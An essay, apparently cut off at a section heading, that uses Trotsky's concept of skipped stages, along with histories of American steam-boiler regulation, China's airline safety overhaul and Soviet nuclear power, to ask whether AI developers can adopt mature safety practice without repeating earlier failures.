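# Trotsky's idea of skipped stages, and whether AI developers can adopt mature safety practice without repeating earlier failures

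## What Trotsky meant by skipping stages

Leon Trotsky built a theory of history on the observation that countries industrialising late can install the newest machinery without first going through the older forms that led to it. Can developers of artificial intelligence (AI) likewise adopt safety practices that aviation, nuclear power and other fields developed through decades of accidents?

Trotsky was one of the leaders of the Russian revolution of October 1917. After losing a struggle for power to Joseph Stalin, he went into exile and wrote *The History of the Russian Revolution*, whose first chapter contains his argument about skipped stages. He wanted to explain why workers had taken power first in Russia, where four in five working people lived by farming, when Marxists had expected this to happen first where capitalism was oldest and richest. It could not have happened if every country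 had to go through the same stages in order. Trotsky was writing about factories, armies and social classes, so applying his argument to AI safety is an extrapolation, and it may fail where the original holds.

### What a latecomer takes, and what becomes of it

Trotsky says that backward countries follow advanced ones, but do not repeat every stage of their past or take things in the same order. He calls the latecomer's advantage the "privilege of historic backwardness", which "permits, or rather compels, the adoption of whatever is ready in advance". People who give up bows for rifles do it in one step, without inventing the weapons in between. Germany and the United States overtook England because they started later, while England's early start left it with a coal industry that had never reorganised itself. Skipping stages means adopting a later form of a technology or practice without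 first going through the forms that led to it. A latecomer can do this only when someone else has already worked out the later form.

Trotsky's words "or rather compels" matter because backward countries, he writes, make their leaps "under the whip of external necessity". Russia's western neighbours were richer and better armed, and a state that fell too far behind them would lose its wars. His own material shows that this pressure favoured some imports over others. War pushed the tsars to import artillery and arms works, but they faced no comparable pressure to import parliaments, and the foreigners who owned much of Russian industry often opposed the struggle for one. A latecomer under pressure adopts what helps it compete, which may or may not include safety.

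Trotsky then says that the possibility of skipping stages is "by no means absolute" and that in the long run it depends on a country's "economic and cultural capacities". His best illustration comes from a 1922 reply to the historian Mikhail Pokrovsky, which he reprinted as an appendix to the book. Trotsky writes that in the First World War, Russia's allies made sure the tsar's army had the most advanced weapons of the day. But Russia lacked most of what makes such weapons useful. It could not manufacture them itself, and it could not move them, or its soldiers, fast enough by rail and water.

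Trotsky says that a backward nation often "debases" what it borrows while adapting it to its own conditions. His example is Peter I, the tsar who brought Western military and industrial technique to Russia around 1700. This strengthened serfdom, because forced labour was the form of organisation Russia had available for the new industries. European weapons and loans later helped sustain the tsarist state in the same way, and that state then held the country back. In both cases, what Russia borrowed worked, but it helped an old institution last longer. A safety procedure could do something similar if its main effect were to reassure people about an operation they would otherwise have stopped.

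Trotsky called the resulting mixture combined development, an "amalgam of archaic with more contemporary forms". He gave figures for it. In 1914, firms with more than 1,000 workers employed 41.4 per cent of industrial workers in Russia and 17.8 per cent in the United States. Firms with fewer than 100 workers employed 17.8 per cent in Russia and 35 per cent in the United States. In the Moscow district, the share employed by the largest firms reached 57.3 per cent. Peasant farming, meanwhile, stayed at the level of the seventeenth century, and income per head was an eighth to a tenth of the American figure. The size of firms is only an indirect measure of technique. It is convincing evidence that Russia had skipped the small workshop, but weaker evidence of how well the giant factories ran. Still, the contrast between industry and farming is real, and Trotsky illustrated it in his reply to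 Pokrovsky with a Belgian or American factory surrounded by villages of wood and straw that burned down every year.

### The stages that cannot be skipped

Trotsky had to defend the idea inside the communist movement before he wrote the *History*. Stalin held that countries develop at different speeds but must all pass through the same stages, and Karl Radek, a prominent Bolshevik, took up the charge that Trotsky wanted to leap over them. Trotsky answered that it was nonsense to say that stages can never be skipped. Marx had described industry as passing from handicraft through manufacture (large workshops without machinery) to the factory, but in Russia the factory had arrived without the manufacture stage. Trotsky allowed that one could instead say Russia did pass through the early stages, but in a form so compressed that they were barely visible. He argued that even a stage that theory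 calls inevitable can shrink to nothing. By his account, Russian workers gave parliamentary democracy only the few hours that the Bolsheviks let the elected Constituent Assembly sit in 1918.

Trotsky also considered it adventurism to try to skip "objectively conditioned" stages in the development of the masses. As long as most workers trusted the moderate socialists or, in China, the nationalist party, the Kuomintang, a revolutionary party could not call on them to overthrow the government immediately. It had to prepare them first, which might take years. Some of these stages could have been avoided. Trotsky blamed Stalin's bad policy for the defeat of the Chinese revolution in the late 1920s, but he thought the Chinese communists still had to live through the stage that followed.

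For Trotsky, then, a country can skip stages in its techniques and institutional forms, but it can't skip the work of convincing large numbers of people. He offers no test for telling in advance which stages can be skipped, and the skippable ones tend to be those the Bolsheviks had skipped, so a reader might suspect him of justifying what they had already done. The distinction is still useful. A company can copy an airline's error-reporting form in an afternoon, but getting its engineers to report their own errors on it is a different kind of task and may well take years.

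### What economists made of the idea

The American economist Thorstein Veblen described the latecomer's advantage before Trotsky did. In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), he observed that one community can borrow another's industrial technique without its religious, commercial and conventional habits, and that those habits never arrive intact when the borrowing crosses a marked cultural frontier. Veblen thought this was largely good luck for Germany, which got British industry without the habits that encumbered it in Britain. Safety practice means the rules, methods, organisations and habits that keep a technology from doing harm, as distinct from the equipment. A good part of it is what Veblen expected to stay behind, so latecomers may borrow a technology without much of the practice that keeps it safe.

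The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the idea its standard academic form. Marx had written that the industrially advanced country shows the less developed one a picture of its own future. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth, because a backward country may develop differently on account of its very backwardness. He argued that such countries could find substitutes for what they lacked. In Fishlow's summary (*Alexander Gerschenkron*, 2003), England could industrialise through the free market, Germany was short of capital and used large banks to supply it, and Russia was short of nearly everything and used the state. Supposed prerequisites turned out to be replaceable, so a field without accidents of its own might find a substitute for them. Fishlow also reports two weaknesses in the scheme. It was based mainly on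 successes and gave little attention to the many countries that failed to develop, and it paid too little attention to the groups competing to control the state. A substitute for accidents in AI safety would raise the same question of who controls its supplier.

Later economists turned Trotsky's "capacities" into a variable. In 1986 Moses Abramovitz wrote of "social capability", meaning the skills and institutions that a latecomer needs before it can use borrowed technology well. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) builds a current model on this idea. Copying is faster than inventing, so the further a country falls behind, the faster it can grow by copying the leaders. Eventually it settles at a fixed distance behind them and grows at the same rate. Its ability to absorb knowledge, through schools, management and institutions, partly determines that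 distance. The distance also grows when frontier techniques do not suit local conditions, a problem that economists call inappropriate technology. For an organisation that runs the newest and most powerful equipment, a permanent lag in safety practice is much worse than the permanent lag in productivity that makes a country poorer.

The Marxist scholar Neil Davidson thinks that these gains for latecomers are only half of Trotsky's theory. In *What do we mean by ... uneven and combined development?* (2014) he argues that the advantage of borrowing is only "uneven development", a common idea that even Stalin accepted. Trotsky's own contribution, in his view, was to ask what the borrowed thing does inside the society that receives it. The tsars built modern arms factories to defend an old regime, but the workers those factories needed brought the regime down. Davidson adds that debasement happens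 in advanced countries too. Trotsky's example was American radio, then the newest technology, broadcasting church sermons that he regarded as prejudice.

The word "backwardness" has also drawn criticism. The sociologist Gurminder Bhambra, whom Davidson (2017) quotes in *Uneven and Combined Development*, objects that the theory treats Europe as the model for everyone else's development. Davidson replies that Trotsky didn't think this, because he expected latecomers to overtake the leaders in some respects and become something new. Davidson adds that only England ever went through the full sequence from handicraft to factory, so skipping stages is normal. This shows that Trotsky didn't expect every country to follow the same path, but it is a weaker defense against the charge that he used Europe as the standard, because he still ranks whole cultures as higher or more primitive. "Late entrant"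 is a more neutral term for a country, industry or company that takes up a technology after others have developed it. Part of Bhambra's objection also applies to safety, since treating aviation's practices as the goal for AI assumes that the two have similar dangers.

### The slow road: American steam boilers

Many people died as steam engineering went through all the stages. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on software safety, tells the story in a 1992 paper that IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) reprinted. James Watt's engines ran at low pressure, and he opposed higher pressure because he expected explosions. But high-pressure engines were more powerful and more economical, and after Watt's patent expired in 1800, many less skilled engineers were willing to build them. These engines exploded on American steamboats, and the US Commissioner of Patents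 estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers added safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated. The explosions continued because nobody properly understood what happened inside a boiler, and because operators had good economic reasons to override the devices and get more work done.

People came to understand boiler explosions partly through deliberate research. In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed some 60 people, after which the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the work. The researchers experimented from 1831 to 1836 and even blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular belief that water in a boiler split into hydrogen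 and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. Few people on the rivers heard of the work, since the separate report had a print run of 500. One important cause of explosions was that the pump feeding the boiler ran off the main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fire going to save time. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. A separately driven pump solved the problem, and owners adopted it widely in the years before 1852.

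Legislation came more slowly, and in bursts. Senator Thomas Hart Benton helped defeat one bill by saying that steamboat owners were nearly all men of the highest integrity, and that he always asked, on boarding, whether the machinery was in good order. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed a law that year. It required inspections without saying what inspectors should look for, and the inspectors earned their income from five-dollar fees paid by the owners whose boats they inspected. A second, stricter law in 1852 required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and allowed them to license engineers. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed the second law.

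Laws explain only part of the improvement in safety. Using estimates of river traffic, Langlois and colleagues found that explosions per million person-miles fell by about three-quarters between 1835 and 1851, before any effective regulation, as mechanics made many small improvements. Traffic grew so fast that many people still died and the public saw no progress. The 1838 law had no measurable effect, but the 1852 law had a large one. The explosion rate in 1853 was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted, though the gap had narrowed by 1860. The economists suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their regressions do not test that, and there were only 500 copies of the research.

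The steamboat law did not cover factories or locomotives, so it did not protect people who worked beside boilers on land. In the 1850s an American boiler exploded almost every four days, according to *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, published by the insurer HSB. Factory owners called the explosions acts of God and expected to lose a worker or two. HSB's founders disagreed, and in 1866 they set up the company to inspect and insure boilers. Its "Hartford Standards" soon became the specification for boiler design, construction and maintenance. An insurer has to pay for explosions, so it has a reason to prevent them even when they are not in the news. But it can inspect only the boilers of owners who buy a policy. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, gives the company's own count of 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880.

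The danger was also growing. A typical working pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. ASME drafted a short set of rules, which the Massachusetts legislature endorsed, and then a national code. Boiler makers protested because they disliked limits on pressure, and railway managers because they wanted their own rules. The code's first edition, dated 1914 but published in 1915, ran to 114 small pages. ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have now written parts of the code into law.

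The common rulebook came more than a century after the first high-pressure engines, and ignorance explains only part of the delay. By Leveson's figures, boiler explosions in 1905 killed 14 people in Britain, which had enforced high standards since the later nineteenth century, and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice Britain's population, which explains very little of the gap. By then, Britain's better practice was already working and had been published in English. American industry, as a late entrant, had the full privilege of backwardness but did not use it for decades.

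Failures taught engineers what breaks and created the will to pay for prevention. The lessons can be written down for others to read, and the Franklin Institute showed that researchers can sometimes learn them by blowing up empty boilers in a quarry. The will is harder to pass on. The Institute's findings were in print for about sixteen years before Congress passed a law that worked, and it was passenger deaths that finally moved legislators to act. A newcomer can read everything an older industry knows and still not have been frightened by it. Skipping stages can therefore work for safety only if something other than failure creates the will to pay for prevention.

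### Two readings, four questions

The question about AI can be read in two ways, and the answers may differ. In the first, AI as a whole is the late entrant, a young field borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Those fields have long experience, much of it gained through accidents, but their machines may not fail in the ways AI systems do. In the second, the late entrants are individual AI companies, which borrow from the companies that came first. Leaders and followers face nearly the same dangers, so the borrowed practices should fit well. But the leading companies' safety practice is itself only a few years old, so they have no mature practice for followers to adopt.

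Trotsky's wording raises four questions that apply to both readings, and to late entrants as different as the builders of Soviet reactors and an AI company founded last year.

| Trotsky's words | The question for a safety practice |
|---|---|
| "whatever is ready in advance" | Was the safety practice ready to borrow? |
| "or rather compels" | Did anything compel its adoption? |
| "economic and cultural capacities" | Was the borrower able to use it? |
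| "debases the achievements borrowed" | Was it weakened in the borrowing? |

A practice that works against one danger can be useless against another. Leveson gives the example of N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers took the idea from hardware, where several copies of a component vote. If each of three components fails randomly and independently once in a thousand uses, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than random wear, and a series of experiments cast doubt on the assumption that separate teams make those mistakes independently. If they tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of the program, most of the benefit disappears. Aircraft makers adopted the method anyway, although its good record was in hardware.

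What a latecomer is compelled to adopt depends on what the outside pressure rewards. Military rivalry led Russia to adopt artillery. Commercial rivalry led American factories to run boilers at 80 pounds per square inch, but the safety rules came from Congress, an insurer with its own money at stake, and a public that had just read about the Brockton boiler explosion. Competition among AI companies clearly pushes a late entrant to match the abilities of the leading models. It is much less obvious that competition pushes the company to match the leaders' safety work, so each case requires finding out who, if anyone, had the power to insist on it.

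The ability to adopt mature safety practice takes more than money and clever staff. The tsar's army had guns but lacked the railways. In safety, the equivalent of the railways might be competent inspectors, or managers who will stop a profitable operation on an engineer's word. Trotsky's unskippable stages also apply here, because people have to believe in a precaution before they will keep it up when it is inconvenient.

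Weakening is the hardest of the four to see from outside, because the practice usually keeps its name. Leveson's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. Earlier machines of its type had hardware interlocks, physical devices that cut the beam if something was wrong. The designers of the Therac-25 left these out and had the software do the checking. The machine still had interlocks and safety checks in name, but they were no longer independent of the software they were supposed to guard against. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave several patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer then added hardware safety devices.

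## China's airlines, which copied foreign safety rules

Flying became safe over about fifty years of crashes, investigations and rule changes. In a 2024 paper, Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Jan Reig Torra measured the improvement in deaths per passenger boarding. Worldwide, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, there was one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, one per 1.3 million in 1988–97 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk falls by about 7 per cent a year, which halves it every decade. Barnett suggests that better equipment, such as collision-avoidance systems, explains part of the improvement. He also credits extensive training and the work of two American agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates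 accidents.

Most countries that built up their airlines late did not start at the current level of safety, though in principle they could have. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–22 the least safe group, which contains most of the world's countries, had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the safest. Its risk also roughly halved in a decade, so these countries are improving at the leaders' pace but not catching up, like the latecomers in the economists' model who stay a fixed distance behind. At one halving per decade, they are about fifty years behind. Barnett remarks that they might, in theory, catch up faster by applying lessons learned elsewhere.

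China did catch up faster. In the second half of 1992, five crashes there killed 310 people, slightly more than a fifth of the world's civilian air-crash deaths that year, though China had only a small fraction of the world's air travel. By 2018–22, Barnett and Reig Torra placed China in their safest group, alongside the United States and the European Union. The safety practice already existed and the Americans were offering it, but China had twenty years of foreign help before serious crashes became rare.

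### Twenty years of help

For decades a single agency, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), operated the country's air transport. A declassified CIA report describes it running passenger and freight services while also looking after navigational aids and airports, the kind of work the FAA did in the United States. Because the CAAC did both, it had to discipline itself.

Theresa Kraus, the FAA's historian, traces the American help to 1982 in *Celebrating a History of Excellence* (2010). That year the FAA gave a Chinese delegation a five-week course in how it judges whether aircraft are fit to fly. It then offered to help China write its own regulations, for a fee. On 14 March 1986 the FAA and the CAAC, China's aviation agency, signed an agreement to exchange staff and technical information. Over the next two years they added annexes on airworthiness training, air traffic control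 and flight simulators. China was also reforming the CAAC, which between 1987 and 1991 gave up the daily running of its airlines and became mainly a regulator, modelled on the FAA.

By 1991 China had copied the American form of organisation. It had also freed its airlines to grow, and their number rose from the six that came out of the old monopoly to 40 by 1994. China Economic Review's *Raising standards*, written at about this time, put the growth of Chinese air traffic at 22 per cent a year over the previous twelve years. At that rate, the industry the new regulator supervised was doubling roughly every three and a half years.

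After the crashes of 1992, *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reported unusually blunt criticism of the agency in the state press. Vice Premier Zhu Rongji had called the agency's management "too lax", and *China Daily* wrote that some airlines had let pilots fly overtime to cope with a 30 per cent rise in passengers. The agency's own experts listed declining crews and maintenance and overly rapid expansion among its problems. Its head, Jiang Zhuping, said he meant to reach international standards within five years.

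In June 1994 a Russian-built Tupolev of China Northwest Airlines crashed a few minutes after leaving Xian, killing all 160 people on board. Andy Pasztor (2007) reports in *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, that the authorities first blamed an engine explosion, then charged five mechanics with wrongly reconnecting part of the autopilot. Boeing's executives feared that a run of Chinese accidents would hurt sales, and barely a week after the crash the company began offering free safety courses to hundreds of Chinese controllers and airline staff. China rewrote its aviation regulations with help from Boeing and later from the FAA. At crucial moments, Chinese officials threatened to stop deliveries of new aircraft until the airlines took a multi-year safety plan seriously.

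At first this seemed to work. China Economic Review's *Service with a smile* counted 29 months without an accident up to December 1996 and credited the CAAC's strong control. In March 1997 a joint American and Chinese team reported that the CAAC met international standards for safety oversight, though it would need more resources to keep up with the industry's growth. But Brandon Fuller's *China's Air Safety Overhaul*, a post for New York University's Marron Institute, notes that crash rates stayed high in the late 1990s.

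On 15 April 2002, an Air China Boeing 767 flew into a hillside near Busan in South Korea, killing 129 people. The crew had prepared badly for the approach. The captain lost sight of the runway and kept descending, and the first officer, who had flown as a 767 copilot only twice before, did not warn him in time. A few weeks later, a China Northern jet crashed off Dalian, killing 112.

The joint team's 1997 verdict was probably accurate, since the CAAC had the powers and regulations that an international standard requires of a regulator. But captains can keep descending without a view of the runway even under such a regulator, and according to Pasztor the pilots in the crashes of the 1990s had "flouted basic rules". China had too few people who followed the rules and too few inspectors to notice violations. In Trotsky's terms this was a shortage of capacity, or what economists call social capability,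 and five-week courses were not enough to fix it.

### A regulator with the power to close airlines

After the two crashes of 2002, China's leaders put Yang Yuanyuan, a veteran airline pilot and the CAAC's deputy director, in charge of the agency. They told him to show that China could meet world safety standards or expect another shake-up. Fuller writes that Yang could shut down airlines that failed to comply and dismiss ineffective regulators. Under Yang, the agency temporarily banned Chinese carriers from flying domestic routes after midnight. He also restricted the formation of new airlines and warned existing ones that he would force them out of the market if they fell short.

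Yang let outsiders examine the results as well. He agreed that specialists from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, would audit every Chinese airline and eventually release their findings. In November 2004 a Bombardier regional jet crashed into a frozen lake seconds after take-off in Inner Mongolia, killing 54. Yang let American and other foreign investigators onto the site within hours. They concluded that the crew had not taken the necessary precautions and that ice on the wings had probably caused the crash.

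Help from abroad also grew. In April 2004 the FAA launched the US-China Aviation Cooperation Program with an American trade agency and ten companies, including Boeing. Kraus reports that it had 42 industry partners by 2010. One project trained Chinese officials in management for several months, mostly in the United States. This was slower and more expensive than sending documents, but the American side had commercial reasons to pay for it. The US transport department official who announced the programme said it would make American products better known in China and lead to more jobs and trade.

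One episode in Pasztor's article suggests that the rules had begun to apply even to top officials. In the summer of 2007, Yang flew with the head of the FAA, Marion Blakey, to an airport at 11,000 feet in the mountains of western China. The Boeing 757 met a gust on final approach, and its pilots broke off the landing and came in from the other side. Yang, who sometimes flew the president's jumbo jet, seemed eager to take the controls but stayed out of the pilot's seat. He told Blakey that his own agency allowed only a few specially trained pilots to land there.

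The dates fit two explanations for the change in 2002, and both could be true. One is domestic compulsion. Chinese officials had known since the 1990s that the FAA was assessing foreign carriers and might restrict Chinese flights to the United States, but the new factor in 2002 was a domestic official who could close an airline and who stood to lose his post if he failed. The approaching 2008 Olympics added a deadline. The other explanation is that the training of the 1990s needed ten years to take effect, as the pilots and mechanics who received it became captains and supervisors.

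A series of disasters pushed China's leadership to act, so the country shortened the stage of learning through accidents rather than skipping it entirely. Boeing calculated in 2007 that the accident rate of Chinese carriers had fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s. This took about twelve years, during which several hundred people died in crashes. At the world's usual pace of one halving per decade, the same improvement would have taken 33 years.

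### Did China just buy safer aircraft?

China was also replacing its aircraft during these years, and modern jets are safer under any regulator. Two of the worst crashes, at Nanjing in July 1992 and Xian in 1994, involved Russian-built planes, and the Xian plane had a spotty maintenance record. If safety improved mainly because China replaced such aircraft, we can learn little from its case about borrowing safety practices.

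New aircraft must have helped, but they can't explain most of the change. The plane that killed 141 people near Guilin in November 1992 was a Boeing 737. The one that crashed at Busan was a Boeing 767, and the regional jet that crashed in 2004 was of a new generation that Chinese carriers had only recently begun to fly. Investigators blamed the last two crashes on what the crew did or failed to do. Airlines elsewhere were buying better aircraft too, yet the worldwide risk of death per boarding only halved between 1988–97 and 1998–2007, while Boeing's figure for China improved tenfold. The measures differ, since Boeing counted accidents and Barnett counts deaths, but the gap between a twofold and a tenfold improvement is large. A better test would compare the safety record of one type of aircraft in Chinese service before and after 2002, but Pasztor's article doesn't include such a comparison.

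Chance is a serious alternative explanation for the improvement, because fatal crashes are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence of greater safety. The 29 quiet months of the mid-1990s had also looked like a turnaround, and Aviation Week's *Airlines in China* cites Boeing's count of 1.2 million flight hours without an accident in 1995. When Pasztor called China an acclaimed leader in air safety, he was relying on less than three years without a jetliner crash, though Chinese airlines had flown more than 8.5 million hours in that time. Boeing's comparison also starts from an unusually bad period, which makes the later improvement look larger.

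The years since are better evidence. Between 2010 and March 2022 China had no commercial crash with more than five deaths, Joe McDonald reported in *China Eastern crash is rare disaster for state-run airlines*. By then it was one of the three largest air travel markets in the world, and luck doesn't explain such a long record over so many flights. American regulators seem to have been persuaded too. In 2017 the FAA agreed to move toward automatically accepting Chinese approvals of aircraft designs, as it already did with Canadian and European ones, according to the South China Morning Post's *US and China forge deal for mutual recognition of aircraft safety approvals*.

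Yang's contribution to this is harder to establish. Fuller's account, like most retellings, rests largely on Pasztor's article, and Pasztor's informants came from Boeing, the FAA and the Chinese authorities, all of whom had reason to be proud of the result. Yang also slowed the industry's growth, which any government willing to displease its airlines could have done. Slower growth would have reduced the danger even if China had copied no American rules.

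### The crash of March 2022

On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside, killing all 132 people on board. Of these, 123 were passengers, who account for four-fifths of the 153 passenger deaths that Barnett and Reig Torra counted for 2018–22 in their two safer groups of countries combined.

Chinese investigators have never published a final report on the crash, though international standards ask them to aim for one within about a year. Most of what outsiders know comes from the NTSB, which took part in the investigation because the aircraft was American. It released its analysis of the flight data recorder on 1 May 2026, after a public records request. At cruising height, the fuel switches of both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff", and the engines slowed. Helen Regan explains in *Flight data bolsters claim China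 Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* that a pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, so moving one by accident is very unlikely. Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB found no technical fault that would explain the crash.

The control wheels then turned back and forth while the aircraft rolled through a full circle. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, thinks two people were struggling and the dive was deliberate. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, agrees that the commands came from the cockpit, but he told reporters that the evidence of a struggle was not "totally conclusive" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash*, 2026). The data also can't show who moved the switches or why, though the cockpit voice recorder might. American investigators recovered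 four recordings from it and sent them to the CAAC without keeping copies.

The CAAC has denied that the crash was intentional. Its last public update, in 2024, repeated that it had found nothing wrong with the aircraft, the crew or the weather. In response to a request for information, the agency warned that disclosure could "endanger national security and social stability", according to a report in *The Times* cited in Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash*. Censors had removed discussion of the crash within days of it happening.

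If someone did crash the aircraft on purpose, the accident is weak evidence about Chinese maintenance or flying skill. China's silence about the findings matters more, because publishing what went wrong is one of the practices it had borrowed. Blakey told Pasztor in 2007 that the Chinese authorities had understood early on that air safety was incompatible with secrecy. They had publicly blamed their own mechanics in 1994 and let foreigners walk over the crash site in 2004. Some of that openness survived in 2022, when American specialists read the recorder, but China did not publish the findings. Under Xi Jinping the state has tightened its control of information about disasters. A modern investigation system now works inside a government that treats its findings as a political risk, which is the kind of combination Trotsky described.

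About half of all international accident investigations lack a final report, according to Matt Ryan's *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (2026), so the practice is weak in many places besides China, including places without censorship. But the lack of a published report does harm anywhere. Cox told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal, that pilots are often reluctant to seek mental health help because they fear losing their licence to fly. If that reluctance played any part in the crash, other airlines have gone more than four years without an official finding to act on.

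### Why rules travel more slowly than machines

The economist Paul Romer used China's airlines to make a general point about catching up. In *Which Parts of Globalization Matter for Catch-up Growth?* (Romer, 2010), he divides useful ideas into technologies and rules. A technology is an idea about how to rearrange inanimate objects, such as the formula for a drug, and would be valuable even to Robinson Crusoe alone on his island. A rule specifies how people deal with one another, so Crusoe would have no use for one. Romer's example is the phrasebook that tells pilots and air traffic controllers which English words to use. When a pilot "declares an emergency" in exactly those words, everyone on the frequency knows what follows.

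Both kinds of idea can be copied without using them up, since anyone can write them down and send them abroad. Romer sums up how they interact in a formula for a country's output, Y:

Y = A(T(T\*, R), R) · F

F stands for the ordinary inputs, labour and capital, and A for how productively the country uses them. T\* is the world's stock of technologies, T is the part of it in local use, and R is the country's rules. R appears twice because rules affect both which foreign technologies get into the country and how well they work there. For example, a Boeing 767 was less useful in a country where crews ignored approach procedures.

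Romer thinks economists wrongly assume that technologies can't be copied and that rules are easy to copy. A few early buyers could start using fax machines while everyone else carried on as before. But if a few pilots and controllers try a new language, the others will pull them back to the old one, because a rule works only when nearly everybody follows it. Changing a rule takes time because many people have to agree.

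The Chinese case fits this only in part. The CAAC rewrote its regulations within a few years, without having to persuade the whole population first, but crews took longer to change what they did in the air. Romer's word "rules" covers both the printed phrasebook and the habit of using it, and the phrasebook was fairly easy to bring across the Pacific. By his account, misunderstandings were still causing close calls around 2010, and regulators in both countries were pressing for stricter use of the standard phrases.

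Romer is more convincing on who pays for the copying. Boeing had invested in aircraft that were worth most under rules like the FAA's, so it gained by helping China adopt such rules. Romer contrasts this with drinking water. Clean water would save many lives in poor countries, but private companies have mostly failed to bring modern water systems there because those systems depend on a state that can regulate a monopoly. Developing such regulation may cost more than a water company could ever earn back.

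China's car industry offers a comparison. Kelly Sims Gallagher's *Limits to Leapfrogging in Energy Technologies?* (2006) examines American car makers' joint ventures in China. These companies already knew how to build cars with modern pollution controls, because American law had required them for years, but they did not bring comparable controls to China until Chinese law began to require them. The technology was far easier to transfer than a cockpit habit, since a factory can install a catalytic converter without changing how anyone drives. But a crash in China could lose Boeing its next order, whereas dirty exhaust cost the car makers nothing. Chinese buyers also had little reason to pay extra for a cleaner car, because most of the health benefit would go to other people.

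## Nuclear power in the Soviet Union and the United Arab Emirates

The Soviet Union pioneered nuclear power. In 1954 it connected the world's first nuclear power station to an electricity grid, at Obninsk near Moscow, and by the 1970s it was building large reactors to its own designs. One of those reactors exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The country had decades of experience with nuclear power by then, but its safety practice lagged behind what was available both abroad and in its own rulebooks. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, had no reactors and no nuclear regulator in 2008. It imported almost everything, including the reactor design, the models for its regulations and many of the people who applied them.

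The most recent foreign lesson came from Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost cooling water in March 1979, its operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. American companies then changed how they trained operators and studied small incidents, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Hans Blix headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards. In his foreword to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), he wrote that these lessons "had not been acted upon in the USSR". He meant above all the systematic study of operating experience, stronger and better-trained staff at the plants, and more attention to how people and machines work together.

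The industry calls this 1992 document INSAG-7, after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, the expert panel that wrote it. Chernobyl's reactor was so different from the American one that no Western repair would have fitted it. But studying small incidents is useful for any reactor, and reactors of Chernobyl's type had already had several.

### A shutdown system that could raise the power

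That type was the RBMK. In any reactor, atoms release neutrons when they split, and those neutrons split other atoms. Slower neutrons do this more readily, and the RBMK used a large stack of graphite to slow them. Water flowed through the stack in about 1,700 channels to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer, so when the water boiled away the power could rise and boil more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being bubbles of steam. In most Western reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction.

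The danger depends on the small fraction of neutrons, written β and well under one per cent, that appear after a delay. This delay keeps changes in power slow enough to control. Reactivity measures, roughly, how far each generation of neutrons outnumbers the one before. If reactivity rises by more than β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The IAEA group cites calculations that losing all the cooling water would add four to five times β in an RBMK that had been running for some time, but the design documents gave the void coefficient as negative.

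The emergency rods, which took 18 seconds to insert fully, were supposed to stop any power surge. Each had a neutron-absorbing section with a graphite section hanging below it. When an operator fully raised a rod, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down again, the graphite pushed the lower water out of the channel. That water had been absorbing neutrons, so power at the bottom of the core could briefly rise before the rod's absorbing section arrived.

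On the night of the accident, the crew were testing whether a slowing turbine could power pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. They had raised nearly all the control rods. INSAG thought it likely, though not certain, that lowering them made the power surge destructive. Nikolai Steinberg, who led the Soviet regulator's inquiry in 1991, is more certain. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor was running normally until an operator pressed the shutdown button at the end of the test, and that its power then rose almost a thousandfold. He compares this to a car accelerating after the driver brakes and switches off the engine.

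The reactor also had no full containment, the single strong shell that encloses most Western reactors. It had separate compartments, and the one around the core could withstand the steam from two burst channels. If more than two burst at once, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne lid and tear open all the other channels.

### Faults that Soviet engineers already knew about

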